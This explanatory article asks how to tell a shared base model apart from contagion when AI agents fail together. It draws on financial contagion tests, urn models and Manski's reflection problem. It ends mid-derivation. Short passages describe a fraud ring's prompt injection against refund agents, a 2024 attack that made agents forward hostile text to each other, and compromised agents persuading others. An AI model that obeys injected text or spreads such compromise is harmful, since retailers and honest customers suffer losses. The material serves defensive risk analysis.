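# Telling a shared base model apart from contagion when AI systems fail together

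## Why many AI systems can fail at the same time, and why the cause matters

Co-failure occurs when two or more AI systems fail on the same task or within the same short period. The systems may run on one underlying model or have learned from the same data. A single event may have hit all of them, or one system's failure may have caused another's. Economists faced the same problem of telling causes apart when stock markets in many countries fell together and when companies defaulted in waves, and they built statistical tests for it. Whether those tests work for AI depends on what the causes are and how they differ.

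Suppose ten online retailers each use an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the shop's policy, and pays or refuses. Each agent makes occasional mistakes. Then, in one week, all ten agents start approving refunds that break their shops' rules, for goods that nobody sent back and orders long past the deadline. The retailers are competitors that share no staff, and each wrote its own agent's instructions.

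Chance is a poor explanation for all ten agents failing together. If each agent independently had one bad week in twenty, all ten would have a bad week at the same time about once in ten trillion weeks. Something connects the agents, and the firms need to find out what it is before they pay for a repair.

### What the ten agents consist of

Few retailers could build the model inside a refund agent. A developer makes a *base model* by training it on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The retailer rents access to the finished model, or downloads it if the developer allows that, and adapts it. The simplest way to do this is with a prompt, a set of written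 instructions, such as the refund policy, that the model receives with each customer's message. The retailer can also *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps several thousand old refund cases with the correct decision attached. Fine-tuning changes the model but does not retrain it from scratch, so a blind spot in the base model can survive in every system built from it.

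An *agent* is a system that uses a model's output to take actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. The model itself only produces output. Ordinary software around it turns that output into actions and passes back the results. Other software gives it tools and memory; for a refund agent, the tools might be the order database and the payment system. Two retailers' refund agents can therefore differ in name, instructions, tools and fine-tuning and still have the same base model. Their customers could not tell, and the retailers may not know that they share a model.

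### Five explanations for the bad week

Perhaps all ten agents run on the same base model, and its developer released an update on the Monday. The new version treats a customer's statement that a parcel is on its way back as proof that it has arrived. The agents can then all make the same mistake without any link between them. This is *shared-model dependence*, which means co-failure that arises because the systems run on, or descend from, the same base model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) think it likely that many agents will end up on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train a leading one, though they note that newcomers have lately done it more cheaply. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made correlated choices when they ran on the same model,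 so one poor decision tended to repeat across many.

Ten agents on ten different base models could still fail together if the models had learned from overlapping data, which is called *shared-data dependence*. Suppose the web pages in everyone's training data include many copies of an old consumer guide that overstates buyers' rights. All ten agents would then get the same cases wrong. The guide alone would not explain why the errors began in the same week. Something must also have brought those cases in, such as the end of a sale. A shared model is also harder to distinguish from shared data when developers train one model on the output of another. In *distillation*, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. The student may have a different maker and base model and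 still repeat the teacher's mistakes.

The trouble may instead have spread from one agent to the next. Suppose the retailers subscribe to a common list of trusted customers, which their agents can read and add to. One agent wrongly lists a fraudster, and the other nine find the entry and pay. *Contact* is any channel through which one system's output, state or load can reach another. Reid and colleagues count messages, written files and calls from one program to another, and they add that agents can affect each other indirectly through a shared environment. *Contagion* occurs when one system's failure makes another system more likely to fail, through contact. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a form that is common with language models, in which one agent makes something up and the agents downstream accept it as a premise.

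Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment on this kind of spread. They took 100 news articles, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions correctly from the text at the start, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Errors therefore accumulate along such a chain, at least with these models, which are now several generations old. But because the same model did all the rewriting, contact and a shared model were both present, and we can't tell from this result how much a chain of different models would have lost.

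The fault may also lie outside the models. All ten firms might host their agents in the same cloud region, a cluster of data centres that one provider runs in one part of the world. If the region's storage fails, the agents cannot look up delivery records, and those with instructions to favour the customer in doubtful cases will pay. This is a *common shock*, one event or hidden condition that raises the chance of failure in many systems at once. Shared infrastructure can also carry contagion. For example, one firm's agent might get stuck in a loop and send millions of queries, which slow the storage for everybody and cause the other agents to fail. Rigobon (2016), in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, describes the financial counterpart, the common lender. A bank lends to two countries with unrelated economies, a crisis in one damages the bank, and the bank stops lending to the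 other.

Finally, customers may be sending different requests. The week after a big sale brings unusual returns that any agent would find hard. Or a fraud ring may have found wording that works and sent it to every shop it can find. The wording may be a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, making the agent act against its own user. A burst of hard or hostile inputs is again a common shock, though it comes from customers' messages rather than the data centre. It too can become contagion. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which the hostile text made each agent forward it to others.

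These causes can act together. If the fraud ring's wording fools only one base model, the seven shops that use it might pay while the other three refuse. The losses would then fall in the same week because of the ring, and at those seven shops because of their base model.

### How the remedy depends on the cause

A firm that guesses wrong can pay for a repair that changes nothing.

| Cause of the bad week | What would help | What would do little |
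|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Different base models across firms; updates in stages | Cutting links between the agents |
| Overlapping training data | Models with separate training data; correct information in the prompt | A new vendor whose model learned from the same pages |
| Contact between agents | Cutting, filtering or checking what passes between them | Different models that all trust the same list |
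| Shared infrastructure | A second cloud region; no payment while records are missing | Different models in the same region |
| Burst of hard or hostile inputs | Filters on incoming messages; a temporary cap on refunds | Cutting links between the agents |

Using different base models helps in the first case because a flaw in one model doesn't affect the shops using the others. Hammond and colleagues recommend such diversity, along with gradual updates and monitoring for correlated behaviour. Diversity helps little if all ten agents act on whatever the common list contains. Closing the list, or having a person confirm new entries, would stop that spread but would not prevent harm from a bad update by a developer that all ten use. Neither measure replaces the other, though they overlap somewhat, since a hostile message that works on only one model will not spread far among agents on different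 models. However, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a theoretical case in which agents on entirely different models still face a common risk because they respond to one another.

The cause matters even when a retailer just wants a second opinion and adds another agent to check the first one's decisions. If both run on the same base model, the checker may approve the same invalid claims for the same reason. If they run on different models, the checker may still read the first agent's written justification and simply accept it. Classical results on pooling judgements assume independent errors, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out, but language-model agents often share training data. Reid and colleagues call the outcome of both routes false consensus. They distinguish a structural pathway, where agents on a common model make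 correlated errors, from a dynamic pathway, where agents come to agree with each other over several rounds.

Some remedies for one cause can make another more likely. Ten shops under attack from a fraud ring would benefit from warning each other, but an automatic feed of warnings is a new channel for contagion, and one false entry could make all ten agents refuse honest customers. A single retailer also can't apply every remedy. It can choose its own model and filter its own messages, but it can't control how many of its rivals use the same developer. It may never learn that their systems failed too, because, as Reid and colleagues observe, organisations discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share what they know.

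Concern about AI agents failing together is fairly recent. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues discussed errors that spread through a network separately from correlated failures among similar systems. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* made both points and added that evidence from deployed systems was still limited. By August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve system but wrote in their own names, were treating a base model shared by many agents as a matter of financial stability.

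### What economists mean by contagion

Part of the finance literature uses the word *contagion* in a narrower sense. In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (1999), a study of three stock-market crises, Forbes and Rigobon reserve it for a significant increase in the correlation between markets after a shock to one of them. They call this *shift contagion* in *Contagion in Latin America* (2000). When the correlation does not rise significantly, they use the term *interdependence*. In their example, the German and Italian markets move together moderately in calm times, so a shock that made them move together much more closely would count as contagion. The United States and Canadian markets move together closely all the time, so a crash that hits both may not count as contagion.

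It is tempting to take interdependence as the finance word for a common cause, and so as the counterpart of a shared base model. Their own framework rules that out. They write the price in market *i* at time *t* as

xᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢXₜ + γᵢaₜ + εᵢₜ

where α is a constant, X stands for prices in the other markets, a for conditions that affect every market (world interest rates, say) and ε for local accidents. Now put invalid refunds in place of prices. β measures how strongly the errors of the other nine agents feed into those of agent *i*, which requires contact, and γ measures how strongly agent *i* reacts to whatever hits all ten. Interdependence means that β and γ stay as they were before the shock. Either of them may be large.

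When a devaluation makes one country's exports cheaper, it hurts that country's competitors through β. This is contagion in the causal sense, because one country's trouble has caused another's, but Forbes and Rigobon would call it interdependence as long as the trade links worked as they always had. Conversely, if γ rises in a crisis, the markets show shift contagion even if none of them affected another. Ten refund agents on one base model could show the same pattern. Their errors might look unrelated for months, until the fraud ring's wording triggered a flaw they all shared. The correlation between their errors would then jump, even though the agents had no contact with each other.

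Economists have not settled on one definition of contagion. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledge that if contagion is whatever the known channels fail to explain, a researcher who overlooks a real channel will find contagion that is not there. Rigobon later wrote that "my own definition has shifted across time" and called the line between contagion and spillover tenuous, since it depends on which channels the researcher put into the model. He thinks shift contagion is the one definition that most of the profession accepts. In *The Big C*, Forbes prefers a broader definition, spillovers from extreme negative events, and uses "interdependence" only for high correlation in all states of the world.

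Below, "contagion" alone has the causal meaning, and "shift contagion" has the narrower one. The title *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* uses the narrower meaning, so it means only that links did not grow stronger in a crisis. Those links could still have been common causes or ordinary transmission. By the same standard, ten refund agents that passed errors to one another at a steady rate all year would be merely interdependent.

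## What joint failures alone can and cannot reveal

Even if the ten retailers pooled many years of records showing which agents failed in which week, an investigator might not be able to tell why the agents failed together. Every pattern of failures can be just as probable under contagion as under a hidden common cause, as an example with an urn of coloured balls proves. In that case, no amount of such data can distinguish the two explanations.

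### One urn, two explanations

Put one red ball and nine black balls in an urn, and draw one at random to decide whether the first system fails this week. Red means failure. Return the ball along with another of the same colour, then draw for the next system. The first system fails with probability 1/10. If it does, two of the eleven balls are now red, so the second fails with probability 2/11, and if that happens the third fails with probability 3/12. All three fail with probability

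(1/10) × (2/11) × (3/12) = 0.0045

Three independent systems that each failed one time in ten would all fail with probability 0.001. The difference comes from contagion, because each failure adds a red ball and makes the next failure more likely. (Success spreads too, since a black ball makes failure less likely.)

Now take three systems that have no contact but run on the same base model. The model's failure rate varies from week to week with customers' requests. Suppose each week's rate p comes from a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has density 9(1−p)⁸ and mean 1/10, so low rates are common and high rates are rare. Given p, the systems fail independently. The probability that all three fail is the average of p³, which is (1×2×3)/(10×11×12), or 0.0045 again.

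| Failures among three systems | Urn (contagion) | Hidden rate (common cause) | Independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.729 |
| One | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.243 |
| Two | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| Three | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.001 |

The order of the failures doesn't help either. In the urn, two failures and then a success have probability (1/10)(2/11)(9/12), while a success and then two failures have probability (9/10)(1/11)(2/12). Both are 0.0136, and the hidden rate gives the same figure. For n systems of which k fail, any particular sequence has the following probability under either mechanism:

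[1×2×…×k] × [9×10×…×(8+n−k)] / [10×11×…×(9+n)]

The two mechanisms give the same probabilities because a failure can be informative without being a cause. In both cases, when the first system fails, the chance that the second will fail rises from 1/10 to 2/11. In the urn, the first failure causes this increase. With a hidden rate, the first failure leaves the rate unchanged but is evidence that the rate is high this week, so an onlooker should raise the estimate by the same amount.

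Contagion and differences in underlying risk can produce the same distribution of clustered events. Coly, Yao and colleagues review the history in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (2016). In 1920 Greenwood and Yule explained clustering by differences in underlying risk, which later writers called "false" or "apparent" contagion. In 1923 Eggenberger and Pólya derived a distribution from "true" contagion, in which one case leads to another. Feller pointed out in 1943 that the two distributions were the same. Counts of insect larvae can also follow the same curve whether clusters of eggs land at random and each produces a random number of larvae, or larvae appear singly in places that differ in how well they suit them. Coly and colleagues conclude that the dichotomy between true and false contagion is itself false. They are right about the distributions, but the mechanisms still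 differ, and quarantine would work only against true contagion.

Bruno de Finetti's theorem generalizes this point. Outcomes are *exchangeable* if reordering them never changes their probability. Any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose hidden bias was drawn at random beforehand. So if the order of failures carries no information, a common-cause explanation always exists, whatever actually caused them.

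Some kinds of contagion make certain orders of failure more likely than others. Suppose each system fails with probability 0.1, or 0.5 if the one just before it failed. Fail, fail, succeed then has probability 0.025, and fail, succeed, fail has 0.005. No fixed hidden rate can produce that difference, but an intermittent outage could, if each system failed exactly when its turn fell within the outage. A flexible enough hidden condition can reproduce any pattern of joint failures without contagion, and so can a model with no common cause, if each system's chance of failure can depend on what happened to the systems before it. Tests on joint failures therefore need an assumption about the form of the hidden cause. Mori (2026) states explicitly in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* that yearly counts of company defaults can favour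 contagion only relative to an assumed model of the economic environment.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski studied a version of this puzzle in which people behave like the other members of their group. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment, which is why it is called the *reflection problem*. Someone who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour could watch any number of people at mirrors without learning whether the image causes the person's movements, the image reflects them, or both respond to something else.

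*Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) distinguishes three reasons for similar behaviour within a group. In an *endogenous interaction*, a person's behaviour depends on how the others behave. In a *contextual interaction*, it depends on the others' fixed characteristics. *Correlated effects* arise when the members are alike to begin with or face the same conditions. For refund agents, contagion is an endogenous interaction, and a shared base model or cloud region produces correlated effects. A contextual interaction would occur if one agent wrote such long notes that the agent reading them lost track of the refund policy, even though the notes were correct. This requires contact between the agents but isn't contagion, because the first agent hasn't failed.

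The distinction affects what a repair can achieve. Manski gives the example of a school that tutors some of its pupils. With endogenous interactions, the tutored pupils' better results improve the other pupils' results, which in turn improve the tutored pupils' results further. The other two explanations imply no such feedback. Similarly, repairing five of the ten refund agents would help the other five only if failures had been passing between them.

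A little algebra shows why outcomes alone don't settle the matter. The model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, comes down to

y = βm + γz

where y is an agent's expected error rate, m is the average error rate in its group, z is the difficulty of its requests, β is the strength of the group's influence and γ is the direct effect of difficulty. Averaging over the group gives m = γz̄/(1−β), where z̄ is the group's average difficulty. Suppose all the agents in a group receive equally difficult requests. Then each has an error rate of γz/(1−β), and an investigator who observes a rate of 10% can explain it in many ways. The agents may make all of these errors themselves, with no influence (β = 0). They may make 5% themselves and owe the rest to mutual influence (β = 0.5), or make only 2% themselves (β = 0.8). More groups of this kind wouldn't help, because each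 reveals only the ratio γ/(1−β).

We can recover β if difficulty varies both within groups and between them. Comparing two agents in the same group reveals γ, because m is the same for both. Comparing groups reveals γ/(1−β), and the two results together give β. This is why the abstract of the published article, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), calls the prospects better when group membership and the direct causes of behaviour are "moderately related". If they are unrelated, all groups have the same average difficulty, so comparing groups cannot reveal γ/(1−β). But the method assumes that the groups have no hidden differences. If the agents in one group also share an undetected flaw, or if contextual interactions are present, the comparison between groups mixes those effects with β.

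It also assumes that the investigator knows the groups. Manski proved that a researcher who doesn't know who influences whom can't work it out from behaviour, and can't even establish that influence exists. Researchers often have to guess at people's social groups, but an operator of AI agents could keep a list of which agents can read, call or overload which others. Overlapping groups may also help. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem is a special case and disappears when people respond to more than one group. An agent would respond to more than one group if, for example, it read two shared lists with different sets of contributors.

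### When connected systems are also alike

People tend to befriend people who resemble them, which sociologists call *homophily*. AI agents may well show the same pattern. Two firms that rent the same base model may also use its developer's tools for connecting agents, so the agents most likely to share a flaw would also be the most likely to exchange messages.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, which would be contagion. Or they may have become friends through a shared taste for thrills, which also makes both of them jump. Or the bridge may be falling apart under both of them. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if there is contagion. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects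 from observational data* (2017) also treats similarity and a shared environment as separate problems. For AI agents, a common base model corresponds to similarity, and a common cloud region corresponds to a shared environment.

Shalizi and Thomas show that checking whether one agent's failure last week predicts another's failure this week isn't enough to establish contagion. Suppose agents A and B are linked, and B failed last week. That failure is a sign that B has some hidden weakness. If linked agents tend to be alike, it is also a sign that A has the same weakness, which would make A more likely to fail this week. B's past failure therefore predicts A's future failure even if nothing passed between them. Adjusting for A's own past failures doesn't remove the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

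Researchers proposed a test based on one-way friendships. If A names B as a friend but B doesn't name A, influence should run mainly from B to A, whereas a common cause should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people whose hidden traits shaped both their friendships and their behaviour, with no influence between them. The estimated effect was still larger from B to A in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when an unbiased test would have given that result in about half. The test failed because people named as friends had systematically different traits from those who named them, and because the relationship between trait and behaviour wasn't linear. An AI agent that many others consult might likewise differ from the agents that consult it, for instance by running on a larger model.

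The opposite mistake, taking contagion for a flaw in the base model, is just as possible. In another of their simulations, people began with choices made by coin toss and then mostly copied their neighbours, who tended to belong to the same social type. Type had no effect on anyone's choice, yet choices soon became associated with it, and the association could reverse more than once within a single run. If agents on the same base model mostly exchange messages with each other, an error that began by accident in one of them could spread through that group and no further. Someone reading a table of failures by base model would then see signs of a flaw in the model that doesn't exist.

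To separate influence from similarity, a researcher has to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that affects either the outcomes or the friendships. Shalizi and Thomas call measuring it completely "Utopian" for people. It should be easier for AI systems because someone knows which base model each one runs on, though the investigator may not. But knowing the base model doesn't reveal the fine-tuning data, prompts or tools, any of which can carry a shared weakness.

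They also mention a simpler idea from a study by Elwert and Christakis, which is to find a third person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but can't have influenced him. How well that person's behaviour predicts Ian's measures similarity alone. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better, the difference is presumably due to influence. For a refund agent, the third party would be an agent on the same base model with no channel to the refund agent.

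### What breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is to intervene. In the urn example, if an engineer corrects the first system when it is about to fail, a black ball goes in instead of a red one, and the second system then fails with probability 1/11 instead of 2/11. Under the hidden rate, the same correction leaves the second system's probability of failure at 2/11, because it is still a bad week. The intervention therefore distinguishes two mechanisms that look identical to an observer. Another option is to intervene on the model, by moving some of the agents to a different one and leaving their connections unchanged.

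Precise failure times can help when order alone does not. An agent that failed before it read another's message didn't catch the fault from that message. Mori expects more frequent observations to help separate lasting changes in the environment from contagion. Self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, use the gaps between failures. But failures in sequence don't prove contagion. If a developer releases a faulty update to one shop after another, the shops will fail one after another without any contact between them.

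A reliable map of contact can rule out contagion between systems that aren't connected directly or through shared infrastructure. But a connection doesn't establish contagion, because healthy agents exchange messages all the time. Records of model lineage similarly show where shared-model dependence is possible, but they have to cover distillation as well as fine-tuning.

With control over both contact and base model, an experimenter can compare four arrangements.

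| | No contact | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Different base models** | Background co-failure from difficult inputs, shared data or shared infrastructure | Background, plus contagion between unlike systems |
| **Same base model** | Background, plus shared-model dependence | All of these, plus any extra contagion that occurs because the systems are alike |

Suppose a pair of agents attempts the same 1,000 tasks under each of four arrangements. In an invented example, both agents fail on 20 tasks when they have different models and no contact, on 60 with the same model and no contact, on 50 with different models and contact, and on 140 with the same model and contact. The shared model alone adds 40 joint failures, and contact alone adds 30. If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be 90. The other 50 suggest that a shared model makes agents more likely to adopt each other's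 errors. But this excess disappears if the effects are expected to multiply. The shared model triples joint failures and contact multiplies them by 2.5, which together predict 150, slightly more than the 140 observed. An experimenter should decide before seeing the results whether to measure the effects as differences or ratios. For a firm that pays for each bad refund, the number of extra failures probably matters more.

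The experimenter also has to assign models and connections at random, or the similarity problem comes back. The comparison has to account for the agents' individual failure rates too. Two independent agents that each fail on 10% of tasks will both fail on 1%, and two that each fail on 20% will both fail on 4%, so a weaker model can look like a more contagious one. Contact can also do harm without contagion, as the long-winded notes did. To isolate contagion, some agents should receive a correct message of the same length in place of a mistaken one.

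### What each cause does to a large fleet

Nagaraj and Lee assume a mechanism and derive the losses it would cause in a large fleet of agents. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of weeks.

In the basic model, each agent's loss is its share of a common shock plus an independent loss of its own. Suppose the shock adds 100 to each agent's loss and strikes in 1% of weeks, and the independent losses average 1. The expected loss per agent is then 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2. In a very large fleet the independent losses average out, so the loss per agent is about 1 in an ordinary week and 101 in a shock week. The shock weeks all fall within the worst 5% of weeks and make up a fifth of them. Expected shortfall, the average loss per agent over that worst 5%, therefore tends to 0.2 × 101 + 0.8 × 1 = 21. Without the shock it would tend to 1. Adding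 more agents doesn't lower the 21, because the shock hits all of them.

Nagaraj and Lee interpret the shock as the effect of a shared foundation model, but their proof requires only that one event hits the whole fleet. A storage failure in a shared cloud region would produce the same 21, so losses of this shape are not evidence that a base model caused them.

Contagion can also produce fleet-wide losses. In their cascade model each agent has c links on average, placed at random, and trouble crosses each link with probability q. The *branching ratio* R = cq is roughly the number of further agents that each failed agent brings down. If R is below 1, a cascade dies out after a few agents, however large the fleet. If R is above 1, it can reach a share S of the whole fleet, where S solves

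S = 1 − e^(−RS)

With four links per agent and a 20% chance of transmission, R is 0.8 and cascades stay small. If the chance rises to 50%, R is 2 and a cascade that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into four isolated blocks would limit the cascade to about 20% of the fleet if the failures start in only one block.

An attack may work on only one base model, so a single-model fleet could have an R of 2 while a mixed fleet with the same links has an R of 0.8. A shared model and contact between agents could therefore do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Mixing models may do less against persuasion, where a compromised agent asks another to do something and gives a plausible reason. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second set of links. If the technical links have an R of 0.8 and the persuasive ones 0.4, neither set would sustain a large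 cascade alone, but together they give an R of 1.2 and an outbreak that reaches 31% of the fleet. Adding the two values is valid only if an agent compromised by persuasion can then compromise others through both sets of links, which Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge is an assumption.

They then let agents respond to each other's losses, using Manski's linear model. Each agent takes on a fraction λ of its peers' average loss, which multiplies the fleet's average loss by 1/(1−λ). With λ = 0.5, the expected loss in the example doubles to 4 and the expected shortfall doubles to 42. But agents that ignored each other would produce the same two figures if the shock cost 200 and other losses averaged 2. A supervisor who saw only fleet totals could not tell the two fleets apart, which is the reflection problem again.

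### Whether deference can work with "nothing held in common"

As long as λ is constant, mutual response only amplifies a common shock. Without one, individual luck still averages out, and the fleet has a higher average loss but no heavy tail. Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem about agents that defer to their peers more in stressful weeks than in calm ones. They assume that each agent runs on a different model and that no shock enters any agent's losses directly.

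In their illustration, rescaled so that each agent's own losses average 1, agents take on 10% of their peers' average loss in calm weeks and 60% in stressful weeks, which make up 3% of all weeks. The fleet's average loss is then 1/(1−0.1) = 1.11 in a calm week and 1/(1−0.6) = 2.5 in a stressful one. The expected loss is about 1.15, but the expected shortfall is about 1.94, however many agents there are. Individual luck averages out, but the whole fleet still moves between 1.11 and 2.5 together, and using different base models would not change that.

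The agents in this fleet all experience the same stressful weeks. The stress never enters their losses directly, but it raises losses across the whole fleet, so it is a common shock, and Nagaraj and Lee go too far when they write that "nothing is held in common". Their own results support this. When they divide the fleet into groups with independent periods of stress, the excess of expected shortfall over expected loss falls to about a fifth of its size with 16 groups and a tenth with 64. They concede that such independence is hard to achieve, since disorder in a market affects everyone.

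The agents also share a disposition to become more deferential under stress. In the same equations, if half of them instead became less deferential by the same amount, the average λ would not change and the heavy tail would disappear. Agents on different models might share this disposition because their developers used similar training data or because their owners adopted the same rules for how agents work together.

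The theorem still shows that different base models are not enough to make failures independent if the agents are in contact and stress makes them all defer more. Both conditions are necessary, because without contact λ would always be zero, and without common stress the variation would average out. This mechanism is contagion whose strength depends on a common shock. Because the links grow stronger in a crisis, it is also shift contagion in Forbes and Rigobon's sense.

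It is unknown whether real agents behave this way, and Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They cite a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee in which language models without special instructions followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals in the same kind of task. That suggests a low λ in ordinary conditions, but the theorem depends on how far λ rises under stress. The four-way comparison would therefore miss the effect unless some runs put the agents under stress, for example with tight deadlines or conflicting information.

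For deployed systems, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that fleet totals can't distinguish between a hidden common factor, contagion and mutual response. They recommend varying who can address whom for reasons unrelated to the failures. Economists call this kind of variation an *instrument*. The operator of the retailers' common list could create it by closing the list to five randomly chosen shops each week. A bad update or a burst of fraud would, on average, affect shops with and without access equally, so a higher failure rate among those with access would suggest that some failures came through the list. A wider gap in stressful weeks would be some evidence that the agents defer more under stress, although the list might also contain more false entries in those weeks.

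## Correlation tests from the study of financial crises

An investigator who arrives after the bad week can't go back and close the retailers' list to five random shops. Economists who study stock-market crashes are in the same position, and for years they tested for shift contagion simply by comparing the correlation between markets before and after a crash. Forbes and Rigobon cite a study of twelve major markets by Lee and Kim, who found that the average weekly correlation rose from 0.23 before the US crash of October 1987 to 0.39 afterwards. (A correlation is 1 when two quantities move in perfect step, 0 when they show no linear relationship and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions.)

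Rigobon compares correlation tests to tracking a virus by counting fevers when there is no blood test. Even without the virus, fevers are somewhat correlated, because pollution or bad food can affect many people at once. Economists likewise have to judge whether markets have become more correlated than usual. But correlations can rise sharply in a crisis even when every link between the markets stays the same.

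### Why turbulence raises correlations

Take two of the refund agents, A and B. Let x be A's failure rate on a given day, in percentage points above or below its average, and let y be the same for B. Suppose that

y = βx + e

where β is the number of extra points in B's rate for each extra point in A's, and e is everything else that moves B's rate. Forbes and Rigobon assume that e is unrelated to x and that its variance is the same in calm and in crisis. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much a rate swings from day to day.)

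Suppose β is 0.3 and, in calm times, x has a variance of 1 and e has a variance of 0.91. B's variance is then 0.3² × 1 + 0.91 = 1. The covariance of the two rates, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Correlation is covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so here it is 0.30.

Now the variance of A's failure rate grows tenfold for a month, an increase that Rigobon describes as common in financial crises. The covariance rises to 3 and B's variance to 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 = 1.81. The correlation becomes 3/√(10 × 1.81), or 0.71. Yet an extra point in A's rate still adds 0.3 points to B's, as before. The correlation rose because A's swings now account for half of B's variance, up from 9%.

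The general formula follows in the same way. Let ρ be the calm correlation, and let the variance of x grow from σ² to (1+δ)σ², so that a tenfold increase means δ = 9. The covariance grows by the factor 1+δ. B's variance grows only by the factor 1+δρ², because only the share ρ² of it comes from A. The correlation that an observer calculates in the crisis, ρᵤ, is therefore

ρᵤ = ρ √[(1+δ) / (1+δρ²)]

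Solving for ρ gives the correction:

ρ = ρᵤ / √[1 + δ(1−ρᵤ²)]

With δ = 9, a crisis correlation of 0.71 corrects to 0.30, so the link has not changed. A crisis correlation of 0.85 would correct to 0.45, which would suggest that the link had grown stronger.

*Empirical Modelling of Contagion* (Dungey, Fry and colleagues, 2003) shows that the corrected test amounts to checking whether the slope of a regression has changed. An investigator could skip the correlations and compare the slope, β, estimated from the calm days with the slope estimated from the crisis days. In the example, the slope is 0.3 in both periods.

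### The Hong Kong crash of October 1997

Hong Kong's stock market fell sharply in mid-October 1997, and markets on several continents followed. Forbes and Rigobon compared Hong Kong with 27 other markets. Their crisis period was the month starting 17 October, and their calm period ran from the start of 1996 to 16 October 1997. They used two-day average returns because the markets were open at different hours. They also adjusted for interest rates in Hong Kong, the United States and the other country, as a rough measure of shocks that affected all the markets.

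Before correction, 15 of the 27 markets had a significantly higher correlation with Hong Kong in the crisis month than over the whole period. By the usual standard, these were 15 cases of shift contagion. Belgium's correlation, for example, was 0.14 in the calm period and 0.71 in the crisis. After correction, only Italy's increase was still significant. The correction lowered the mean crisis correlation across the 27 markets from 0.53 to 0.32, compared with a corrected mean of 0.22 in the calm period. Forbes and Rigobon found the same pattern in two other crises.

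| Where the crisis began | Markets compared | Significant rises before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
| Mexico, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| United States, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

They also varied the dates, the length of the returns, the interest-rate adjustments and the market where the 1997 crisis supposedly began. The number of cases ranged from 0 to 17 before correction, but never exceeded 4 after it and was usually 0 or 1.

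These results are good evidence that raw correlations exaggerate shift contagion, but much weaker evidence that no links changed. Even after correction, 17 of the 27 correlations with Hong Kong were higher in the crisis month than over the whole period, and those of France and Spain had roughly doubled. One month of returns was too little data to rule out chance for rises of this size. Forbes and Rigobon's test was also stricter than usual. Their reported figures equal the rise in correlation divided by the sum of the two standard errors (the typical chance error in each estimate), whereas the usual formula divides by the square root of the sum of their squares. By the usual formula, Spain would have counted as a second case, and France would have narrowly missed.

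*Testing for contagion using correlations* (2001) warns that crisis periods typically contain few observations, which seriously reduces the chance of detecting a real change. Suppose two agents have a correlation of 0.30 over 400 calm days and a corrected correlation of 0.50 over 20 crisis days. By a version of the test that Dungey and colleagues set out, the difference is not significant. It would become significant only if the crisis lasted about 57 days with the same correlation, and most firms would have switched the agents off by then. Hourly records would provide more observations, but the hours within one incident are not independent of each other.

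A further problem is that AI failure rates are measured by counting errors, which makes them noisier when errors are common. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day has about 4.6 times as much chance variance at a 10% failure rate as at 2%. B's own noise may therefore grow during an incident, but the correction assumes it doesn't. In the first example, if the variance of e had also grown tenfold, the raw correlation would have stayed at 0.30 and the correction would have wrongly cut it to 0.10. Comparing slopes avoids this error.

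### What happens when the cause is shared

The correction has a more serious weakness for AI systems. Forbes and Rigobon say it holds only if A and B don't influence each other in both directions and no unobserved shock affects both. They cite preliminary results suggesting that neither problem mattered much for their three crises. But such a shock affects two agents on the same base model whenever customers' requests trigger a flaw in the model.

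Suppose A and B have no contact at all. Let f be the effect of the shared flaw on a given day, and let

x = f + u and y = 0.6f + v

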